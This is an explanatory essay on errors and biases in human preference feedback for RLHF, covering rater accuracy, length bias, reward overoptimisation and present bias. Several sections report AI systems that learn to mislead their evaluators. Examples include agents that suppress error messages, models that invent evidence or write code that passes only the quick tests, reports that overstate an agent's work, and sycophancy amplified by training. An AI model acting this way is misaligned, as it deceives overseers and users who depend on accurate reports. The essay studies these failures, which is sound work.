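The researchers' own figures come from small samples. Their 300 responses covered five styles, so each style had about 60. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three responses. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers is much larger.

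The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses and look for seven kinds of error.

In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in a response to a different prompt. Raters gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also marked these responses as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although a true statement remains true under the wrong prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first, which then affects how they judge individual errors. If so, separate ratings of accuracy will partly reflect how much the rater liked the answer.

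Responses that seemed more assertive tended to get higher scores for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, because a good answer may also sound more assertive.

### Length and formatting

Raters in the same study preferred longer responses until the text became repetitive. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI judges, found a slight preference for length among both. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, AI judges chose it about 60% of the time, and people favored longer answers slightly more. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in some languages contained gibberish. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, found a much stronger preference in Hindi, where people picked the longer answer as more relevant 85.6% of the time.

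The longer answer may have been the better one, so none of these figures is an error rate. To find errors, researchers have to compare length with quality. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that preference models choose longer answers even when those answers are no better or are worse. It also finds that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attributed to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

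A developer can't fix the problem just by favouring short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models with long and short versions of the same correct answer, each set against an incorrect one. An older model did no better than chance at normal lengths but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Some newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a correct one.

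### Checking raters against experts

More recent studies suggest that raters' accuracy depends heavily on how much they have to read and whether the task leads them to look things up.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers to judge summaries. The study screened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% of the workers passed the check, which was designed to be simple and visible, while two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed it. The paper concludes that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with potentially subjective judgements.

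*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 crowdworkers in the United States repeat text-coding tasks from published research. They coded only 20 texts per task to limit fatigue, but still agreed with the original coders less often than language models did, and less often than the original coders agreed with one another. The original coders were trained but can also be wrong, so these comparisons measure agreement with them rather than accuracy.

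Crowds did much better when the whole item was short. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six screened German speakers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. An expert who had not seen their labels agreed with their majority label on 88.3% of 120 comments, and on 96.3% of those where they were unanimous.

Ordinary people can also check facts when checking is part of their task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a long series of studies in which crowdworkers judged the truth of public statements. The workers searched for evidence, consulted several sources and wrote justifications. Their verdicts often matched those of expert fact-checkers, and workers who wrote better justifications tended to be more accurate.

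People did not choose between chatbot answers in any of these four projects, so none of them gives an error rate for preference data. The figures from Hosking and colleagues are closer to that task, but they come from 2023 models.

### When the rater has to guess

A crowdworker with a search engine and half an hour could have found many of the errors that Hosking and colleagues found, but no amount of time would have revealed the gap between the robot hand and the object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this second problem, which it calls partial observability, where the rater sees only part of what the AI system did or caused.

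They model a rater who knows that something is hidden and makes a guess about it. Let s be everything that happened, and G(s) its value to the rater. The rater sees only o, such as a log file. Different events can produce the same log, so the rater gives each possibility a probability, B(s given o), and values the log at the average:

V(o) = sum over all s of B(s given o) × G(s)

The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with V(o) as the score. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns how good the work looks to the rater, and training maximises that apparent quality.

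Suppose a successful task is worth 1 and a failed one 0. A rater who sees no error report believes the task succeeded with probability 0.8. The rater then values a hidden failure at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and a failure that the agent reports at 0, though both are worth 0 to the user. With the formula in its simplest form, the rater prefers the hidden failure about 69% of the time, whereas a rater who saw everything would choose each equally often.

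Suppose the agent can work in three ways. With a brief log, it works carefully, succeeds 70% of the time, and prints only errors. With a full log, it does the same work but also prints proof of every success, and the clutter lowers the value of a success to 0.9. With errors suppressed, it uses a quicker method that succeeds only 50% of the time, and it prints nothing whether it succeeds or fails.

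| Method | Average true value | Average score from the rater | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief log | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Full log | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors suppressed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The brief log is the most useful to the user but gets the lowest score. Raters can't tell its successes from hidden failures, so each success scores only 0.8, and each failure scores 0. Training would favor suppressing errors. If the developer made that impossible, training would favor the full log.

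A more suspicious rater doesn't solve the problem. If the rater believes that a silent log means success with probability p, the brief log earns 0.7p, suppressing errors earns p, and the full log earns 0.63. The brief log never earns the most. Suppressing errors does when p is above 0.63, and the full log does when p is below 0.63.

### Looking good and proving it

Lang and colleagues name two failures, each defined by comparison with the behaviour that is truly best. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the work by more on average, and the work earns a higher score. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work by less, but the work is worth less. In the example, suppressing errors is deceptive inflation and the full log is overjustification. Suppressing errors also technically meets the definition of overjustification, since it leaves fewer successes for the rater to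 undervalue.

The researchers call a system "deceptive" if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive.

Overjustification can be harmful even though the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Instead, the student spends the full hour going through last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about that work, but the two never discuss what to do next.

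Their main theorem states that when training on a partial view leads to the wrong behaviour, at least one of these two failures must occur. The reasoning is short. For any behaviour,

average score − average true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

When neither the truly best behaviour nor the highest-scoring one is best on both measures, switching from the first to the second raises the score and lowers the true value, so the score minus the true value goes up. This difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the overestimate must rise, the underestimate must fall, or both.

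The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest score. It also assumes a single rater whose values don't change and whose choices follow the formula. Lang and colleagues know that real people don't choose this way, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also extend the argument to direct preference optimisation. The theorem doesn't establish how large the failures will be, and a partial view does no harm if the behaviour that looks best is also the best.

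The rater's mistake also depends on not knowing how the agent works. An ideal rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would score it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. In the example, that rater would give a silent log a score of 1 under the first method, which reports every failure, and 0.5 under the third. Real raters can't know exactly how a model behaves while it is still changing in training.

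Lang and colleagues checked their predictions in small simulations that used a formula in place of a human rater. In one, an agent had to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running programs on a graphics card. It could discard any error messages from the second step. The agent switched from hiding errors to leaving them visible at exactly the level of rater suspicion that the theory predicted. In another, the agent could print a long log to prove that an installation had worked, and its behaviour matched the theory in all but four of the settings tested. These results confirm the mathematics but are little evidence of how often people are fooled. For that evidence, the researchers cite experiments with real training, including one by Wen and colleagues on raters with limited time.

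### Correcting for what the rater can't see

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed about hidden events could account for those beliefs. The reward model would learn which values best explain the raters' choices, given what they thought had happened, rather than which behaviour they prefer. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the method found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck.

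The fourth case has a more basic problem, because the log of a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The rater never sees a log that separates the two, so comparing logs can't reveal whether the rater would mind the suppression. More generally, if two sets of values give every possible log the same average value, they lead to the same choices, and raters' feedback can't be used to distinguish them, however much is collected. A system that learns the wrong set may still hide errors.

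When the choices determine the values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result. But developers don't know these beliefs even roughly, and they differ from person to person. People also don't hold beliefs about every file and setting on a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest that future models should describe what people expect about the few features they care about, such as whether the program runs.

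### Work by AI agents

In an ordinary chat, the rater can read the whole answer. But an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, does much of its work where the rater can't see it. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT searching the web, where the user can press thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the pages ChatGPT read. A coding agent may change dozens of files and run hundreds of commands, then report in one paragraph that everything works.

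Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes that the final report doesn't mention. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that the agent neither fixes nor reports. A task of 10 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a task of 200 steps about 87%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and agents often correct their own, so these figures are only illustrative. But the report on the longer task may be no longer than the report on the shorter one, and a rater who reads only the reports can't tell which task is more likely to contain an unreported mistake.

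Giving the rater the full log may not help much, because it may run to thousands of lines. A rater with a few minutes will probably look for quick signs of success, such as a message that all tests passed, and won't notice that the agent deleted the failing test.

The agent also writes the report itself, whereas the robot hand could block the camera's view but couldn't choose what the camera recorded. Lang and colleagues leave this out of their analysis by assuming that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world. They do mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the money is growing.

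Programs can check some of the hidden work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to studying such records, recommends direct measurement or one careful grader for facts such as whether a command succeeded, and several people for judging harmfulness, quality or tone. Specialised topics often need experts. An automatic check would catch the failed installation in the example, but it wouldn't show whether the user needed the package or whether installing it broke something nobody thought to test.

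Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few labor-intensive inspections of the full record with many quick ratings of the visible part. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did. That would help only if the system answered truthfully, and the researchers say that getting it to do so reliably is an unsolved problem.

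## What does training do with raters' errors?

Random errors by raters mostly make learning slower and more expensive. Systematic errors teach the model the wrong idea of what people want, and further training can then make its answers worse.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose 75% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but slips of attention reverse one label in ten, whichever answer the rater meant to pick. Call the true share p and the share of reversed labels e. The recorded votes for A are the votes for A that survived plus the votes for B that flipped:

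recorded share for A = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e

With p at 75% and e at 10%, the recorded share is 70%. The preference looks weaker, but A still wins, and the same holds for every pair as long as e stays below 50%. When e is 50%, every pair looks like a tie.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. The gap shrinks more for strong preferences. When a 99% preference becomes 89%, it falls from 4.6 to 2.1. A language model trained on smaller gaps moves less far from its starting point, roughly as if the developer had raised β, the constant that limits this movement.

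Random error also makes labeling more expensive, because it narrows the preferred response's lead, and a narrower lead takes more labels to detect. When raters are almost evenly split on a pair, a 10% error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1.6, and a 30% error rate multiplies it by about 6.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose raters make no careless mistakes, but they all overrate longer answers. If a short answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than a long one, raters without this bias would pick it 62% of the time. If the bias adds 1 to the long answer's score, raters pick the short answer only 38% of the time, however many labels the developer collects.

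Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model, because at the optimum it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(score gap / β). Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and raters favour agreement over correction by 55% to 45%. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, which raises the rate to 65%. If raters had favoured correction by the same margin, the rate would have dropped to about 3%.

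Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism more generally in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement with a belief stated in the prompt if the starting model's answers that endorse the belief earn a higher reward on average than its answers that don't. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent this increase. To apply it, a developer would need to recognise when an answer endorses the user's belief.

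Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite some evidence that raters have this tendency. In an analysis of existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

### Picking the highest score

Some developers improve answers without retraining the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This method makes the effect of errors easy to calculate.

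Let each answer's score be the sum of its value to the user and a bias, which is whatever else raises or lowers the score. Assume both follow a normal distribution, and measure everything in units of the spread (standard deviation) of value. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in value is therefore

2.51 × covariance of value and score / standard deviation of score

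The table shows the result of best-of-100 selection in three cases.

| Spread of bias | Correlation of bias with value | Change in score | Change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | +3.5 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | +5.6 | +1.1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +4.0 | −0.3 |

In the top row, value and bias contribute equally to the score, so half of the improvement in score is a real improvement in value. Doubling the spread of the bias makes the score rise faster and value rise more slowly. A bias that is unrelated to value weakens selection for value but does not reverse it.

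The bottom row describes a bias toward appealing answers when those answers tend to be less useful. For example, an answer that tells users what they hope to hear may leave out a warning they need. Selecting the highest-scoring of 100 answers then gives a slightly worse result than picking one at random. The developer would still see the score rise by 4.0, more than in the top row, where the answers did improve.

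Value falls when the bias is negatively correlated with value and the spread of the bias, multiplied by the strength of that correlation, exceeds the spread of value. If the bias has twice the spread of value, value falls when the correlation is more negative than −0.5. If the spreads are equal, no correlation is strong enough to make value fall.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Developers had often seen models get worse under prolonged training against a reward model, a problem known as overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project instead. In each pair of answers, it labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these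 labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, and tracked the scores the larger model gave the results.

The large model's score first rose and then fell, under both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. The small models' scores kept rising. The researchers expressed the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio that Ouyang and colleagues used in their penalty for drift. For best-of-N selection it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 when N is 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

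score = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The curve peaks when d equals a/(2b) and falls after that. The team chose this formula based on tests with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d.

Value can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the score changes along the way. For example, extra detail may improve a short answer and ruin a long one, while the reward model keeps adding points for detail. A fixed negative correlation would make value fall from the start. Gao and colleagues prove that independent, normally distributed noise in the score, as in the top two rows of the table, could not have caused the fall.

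The labels in this experiment contained no random error, since the large model always chose the answer it scored higher. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without careless raters. A reward model trained on a limited number of perfectly consistent choices can still generalise wrongly from them. The experiment can't measure the harm from raters' systematic errors, though, because the large model was itself trained on human choices. If the InstructGPT contractors overrated confident answers, the large model probably did too, and those answers would have counted as good in the experiment.

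More comparisons and larger reward models both led to higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drift had the same effect as stopping the training early, and didn't raise the quality reached at a given amount of drift. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

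### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons. In their model, the values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and q the chance that an answer in the data is also a possible answer to a new prompt. The average gain in value can't exceed

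σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2qM)))

M comparisons limit the data to at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. Even with perfect selection, picking the best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ gains at most about σ√(2 ln n) over the average draw. Once the drift K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, further drift brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation.

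Because logarithms grow slowly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million when q is 1 roughly doubles the permitted drift but raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%. The researchers tested the law by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model, instead of people, label up to 300,000 comparisons, then training smaller reward models on them. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. It also held when they added random error to the labels, which fits the calculation above.

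The law uses the labelling model's score as the true score. A developer can therefore use the law to estimate how closely a system can come to satisfying the raters, including on points where the raters are all wrong in the same way.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of optimisation, while Wu varied the share of wrong labels. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, trained reward models on the results, and tested the models on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

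One of Wu's measures, the reward signal, is the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. According to a fitted curve, it halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks the way the rater did, hardly changed. It fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong, and DeBERTa's stayed above 61% even at 30%.

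If labels become less reliable, the gaps between scores should shrink, but their order can stay the same, so halving the signal doesn't necessarily halve the quality. Accuracy on human labels is a weak test of quality because the test labels contain errors too. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, the formula for the recorded share also applies to accuracy, and a true loss of 10 points shows up as a loss of only 5. DeBERTa's ranking differed from that of its uncorrupted version on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were wrong, and on 20% when 30% were wrong.

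Wu also tested the corrupted models in best-of-N selection. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, a corrupted reward model picked one, and the uncorrupted reward model scored the pick. The gain from selection shrank as corruption rose, and at 50% it disappeared. The corrupted model's score for its pick still rose with N. That would happen with any score, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of 8. A developer who watches only the reward model's score therefore can't tell whether selection is helping.

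It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, DeBERTa changed its ranking on 23% of test pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% with the smallest gaps, it changed its ranking on 40%, nearly as many as when half of all labels were wrong. Raters also waver most on close calls, but their indecision would reverse only about half of those labels, whereas Wu reversed all of them. The experiment is more like a habit that raters share for settling close calls, such as always picking the longer of two similar answers.

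Random errors may even strengthen a bias already in the data. The correlation between the DeBERTa models' scores and answer length was 0.16 with uncorrupted labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels wrong, although the swaps favoured neither long nor short answers. The correlation may have risen because a model can pick up a simple feature such as length from unreliable labels more easily than it can pick up accuracy.

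### Biases in recent reward models

Raters' reliance on surface cues matters more because reward models learn it. *One Bias After Another* tests five reward models, including the one that led a standard benchmark at the time. Besides the problems with length described earlier, it reports a bias against admitting doubt. When the researchers put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at ranking those answers above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without such a phrase than with one. A language model trained on these scores would score higher by sounding sure, whether or not it was right.

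The same researchers tested reward models for sycophancy. They took questions on which each model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The least affected model then gave the highest score to an answer that agreed with the user 23.7% of the time, and the most affected did so 63.3% of the time.

They also tried to remove the biases without retraining. For hedging, they compared a model's internal activations on the same answers with and without a phrase expressing doubt, then subtracted the direction of the average difference from the activations before the model computed its score. The method reduced the biases on length and hedging and, in some models, the bias towards certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell by less than one percentage point. When the researchers corrected for length and used the reward models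 to pick from 64 answers to each maths problem, the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method failed on sycophancy. Anything that reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. That makes sense, because a user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer. An answer's length can change without affecting its correctness, but a reward model that ignored users' suggestions would lose useful information.

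Raters may not be the source of all these biases. Three of the five reward models shared a training method but used different underlying language models, and they sided with a mistaken user 23.7% to 43.1% of the time. So the underlying model evidently matters too. The researchers didn't train language models using the reward models' scores, so they can't tell how much of each bias would appear in a chatbot's answers.

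### Does training teach models to mislead people?

If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing ones, training might make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which became some of the most disputed evidence on the subject.

The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a language model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and about 34 tests per problem determined whether the program was correct.

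The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage. They didn't have enough human data to train a reward model for programming, so they automatically rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Whether a program passed these two tests correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another's (0.63).

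Thirty-five people hired through Upwork then judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgements. The researchers had removed candidates who did badly in a training round.

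The table shows the results. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
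| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. When a model had been trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators did worse than chance at judging its outputs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. They were not trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

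The outputs suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant and its arguments more consistent. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on simple tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

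Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the models misled evaluators far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Their main claim was that misleading behaviour had arisen by itself from standard training. Earlier studies had mostly produced it deliberately, for example by training a model to hide flaws in the code it wrote. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on one of those earlier models did little better than guessing on theirs.

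### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the process was standard. They reran the original code, planning to build on the work, and found that the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the inputs. During training, the code cut each prompt to a few hundred tokens, so the model received only the beginning of the passage. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the passage. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward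 models couldn't have recognised it, which left them little to reward except a persuasive argument.

The critics then reran the reading task with the Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

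The critics had changed several things at once, so they ran another test in which they cut the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Showing the full passages therefore explains most of the improvement in accuracy, but not why the decline disappeared, since it also disappeared when the passages were cut. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed the decline, but the critics didn't test them separately. Their summary nevertheless attributes the decline entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

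The critics didn't repeat the human study either, which matters most for the last test. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its reward rises could still be getting better at defending wrong answers, and only human evaluators could show whether it was. The critics describe their evidence as partial, and they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products trained on user feedback, but doubt that the experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary training with paid raters.

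### The reply, and what remains

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement published with another version of Chandna and colleagues' critique. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because they wanted to study what a model learns from weak supervision, and that they never instructed, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model that judged arguments because real raters don't have time to check long articles. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to do without this. They stand by their claim, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between unintended and intended deception.

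The critics' complaint that the paper never mentions these limits is partly unfair, because an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the table doesn't show that the code cut the text, and a reader of the main paper would not guess that the model was answering questions about passages it had mostly not seen.

The defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the language model. A rater who can't check an answer against its source is a realistic problem, and the robot hand described earlier exploited a similar one. Even so, the human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward model didn't have the passage at all. And in ordinary use, a company that wants a model to answer questions about a document gives it the document. Without the passage, the language model's possible answers hardly differed in how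 likely they were to be right (value, in the earlier calculation), so almost all the differences in reward came from how persuasive they were (bias).

The human evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, and nobody has questioned that finding. The reading experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to defend wrong answers convincingly when it has no way to find the right answer, but poor evidence of how often this happens when it does. The rerun suggests that a model that can find the right answer may earn its reward by becoming more accurate.

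The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code. But most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. The experiment rewarded the model for passing two easy tests rather than for satisfying human preferences, so it shows what can happen when a model trains against the kind of quick check that people make. The critics didn't retrain the programming model, so we don't know how much of the 14-point rise in evaluators' errors would remain with complete descriptions.

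## Why might what people prefer now differ from their long-term interests?

Even if a developer solved every problem described so far, so that raters saw the whole answer, had time to check it and noticed every error, their labels could still teach a model to give answers that leave people worse off. The student who preferred a full solution to a hint the night before her exam judged both answers correctly, but her choice may still be bad for her because of what happens after she reads the solution.

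A tired student might choose a finished answer over an explanation of the method for at least three reasons, and her preference label would be the same in each case. She might wrongly expect to remember the method in the morning. She might know that she won't remember it, but care more about getting to bed. Or she might feel a pull towards the finished answer that she neither enjoys following nor approves of. A warning about the exam could correct her mistake in the first case, but it would give her no new information in the second.

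### Wrong predictions

Economists usually infer how much people value something from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, and distinguish it from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain the outcome brings. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock whenever he takes out the toast. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him, but the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

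People with good memories also choose according to what they expect to feel, and Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe two errors in these forecasts. People underestimate how much they will get used to a change in their circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are paying attention to at the moment (the focusing illusion).

A chatbot's answer directs the reader's attention. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in another city. One answer dwells on the higher salary, and another gives equal space to the longer commute. The reader may prefer the first because salary seems to matter most while they are reading about it, even if every fact in both answers is right. If many readers are swayed this way, their preferences will be systematically biased.

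### Too much weight on the present

Even if the student's forecast is accurate, her choice may depend on when she makes it. Suppose a finished answer is worth 6 to her when she gets it and 0 later, while a guided explanation is worth 1 when she gets it and 8 later. She halves the value of anything in the future. The table compares her judgement on the spot with her judgement a week ahead, when she thinks about which kind of help she will want.

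| | Worth now | Worth later | Judged on the spot | Judged a week ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished answer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Guided explanation | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 |

If she chooses on the spot, she halves only the explanation's later benefit, so she prefers the finished answer by 6 to 5. If she chooses a week ahead, both parts of both answers lie in the future, so she halves everything and prefers the explanation by 4.5 to 3. Economists call this pattern present bias. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) draws on models of it by David Laibson (1997) and others, in which people are impatient now but want their future selves to be patient.

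The weight need not be one half. If she multiplies everything that comes later by b, then when choosing on the spot she prefers the finished answer if 6 is more than 1 + 8b, or b is below 0.625. When choosing a week ahead, she compares 6b with 9b, so she prefers the explanation for any positive b.

A student who simply cares less about the future would behave differently. Suppose the later benefit arrives a week after the answer, and she halves the value of anything for each week she has to wait. On the spot, she also rates the answers 6 and 5. A week ahead, she rates them 3 and 2.5, so she still prefers the finished answer. Her preference may be unwise, but it stays the same over time. A single label can't show which kind of student gave it.

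If these values were scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, students would choose the finished answer 73% of the time when asked on the spot, but the explanation 82% of the time when asked a week ahead. The developer would therefore train its model to favor finished answers or explanations depending on when it asked the students.

Present bias probably affects users' ratings more directly than those of paid raters. If a student asks a question the night before an exam, a contractor rating the answers doesn't face that exam and may judge them as calmly as the student would have a week earlier. But the contractor may also reward whichever answer does what the prompt asked, so the student's impatience when she wrote the prompt can still affect the rating.

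### Wanting what one does not enjoy or endorse

Neuroscientists have found that how strongly an animal pursues a reward can change without any change in how much the animal likes it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review this work, which they began in the 1980s, when most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. The team destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate voluntarily again, but they licked their lips as much as other rats when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more eagerly without showing more signs of liking it.

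Robinson and Berridge call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks. Cues such as the sight of a drug can trigger it, and a person may not feel it as a conscious desire. They describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons, one that delivered a very low dose of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

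The theory concerns drug addiction in vulnerable people, and Robinson and Berridge stress that most people who try drugs never become addicted. These experiments show that a choice can be poor evidence of enjoyment, even when the person choosing has nothing to gain from misreporting it. They don't show that chatbots affect anyone the way drugs affect people who become addicted.

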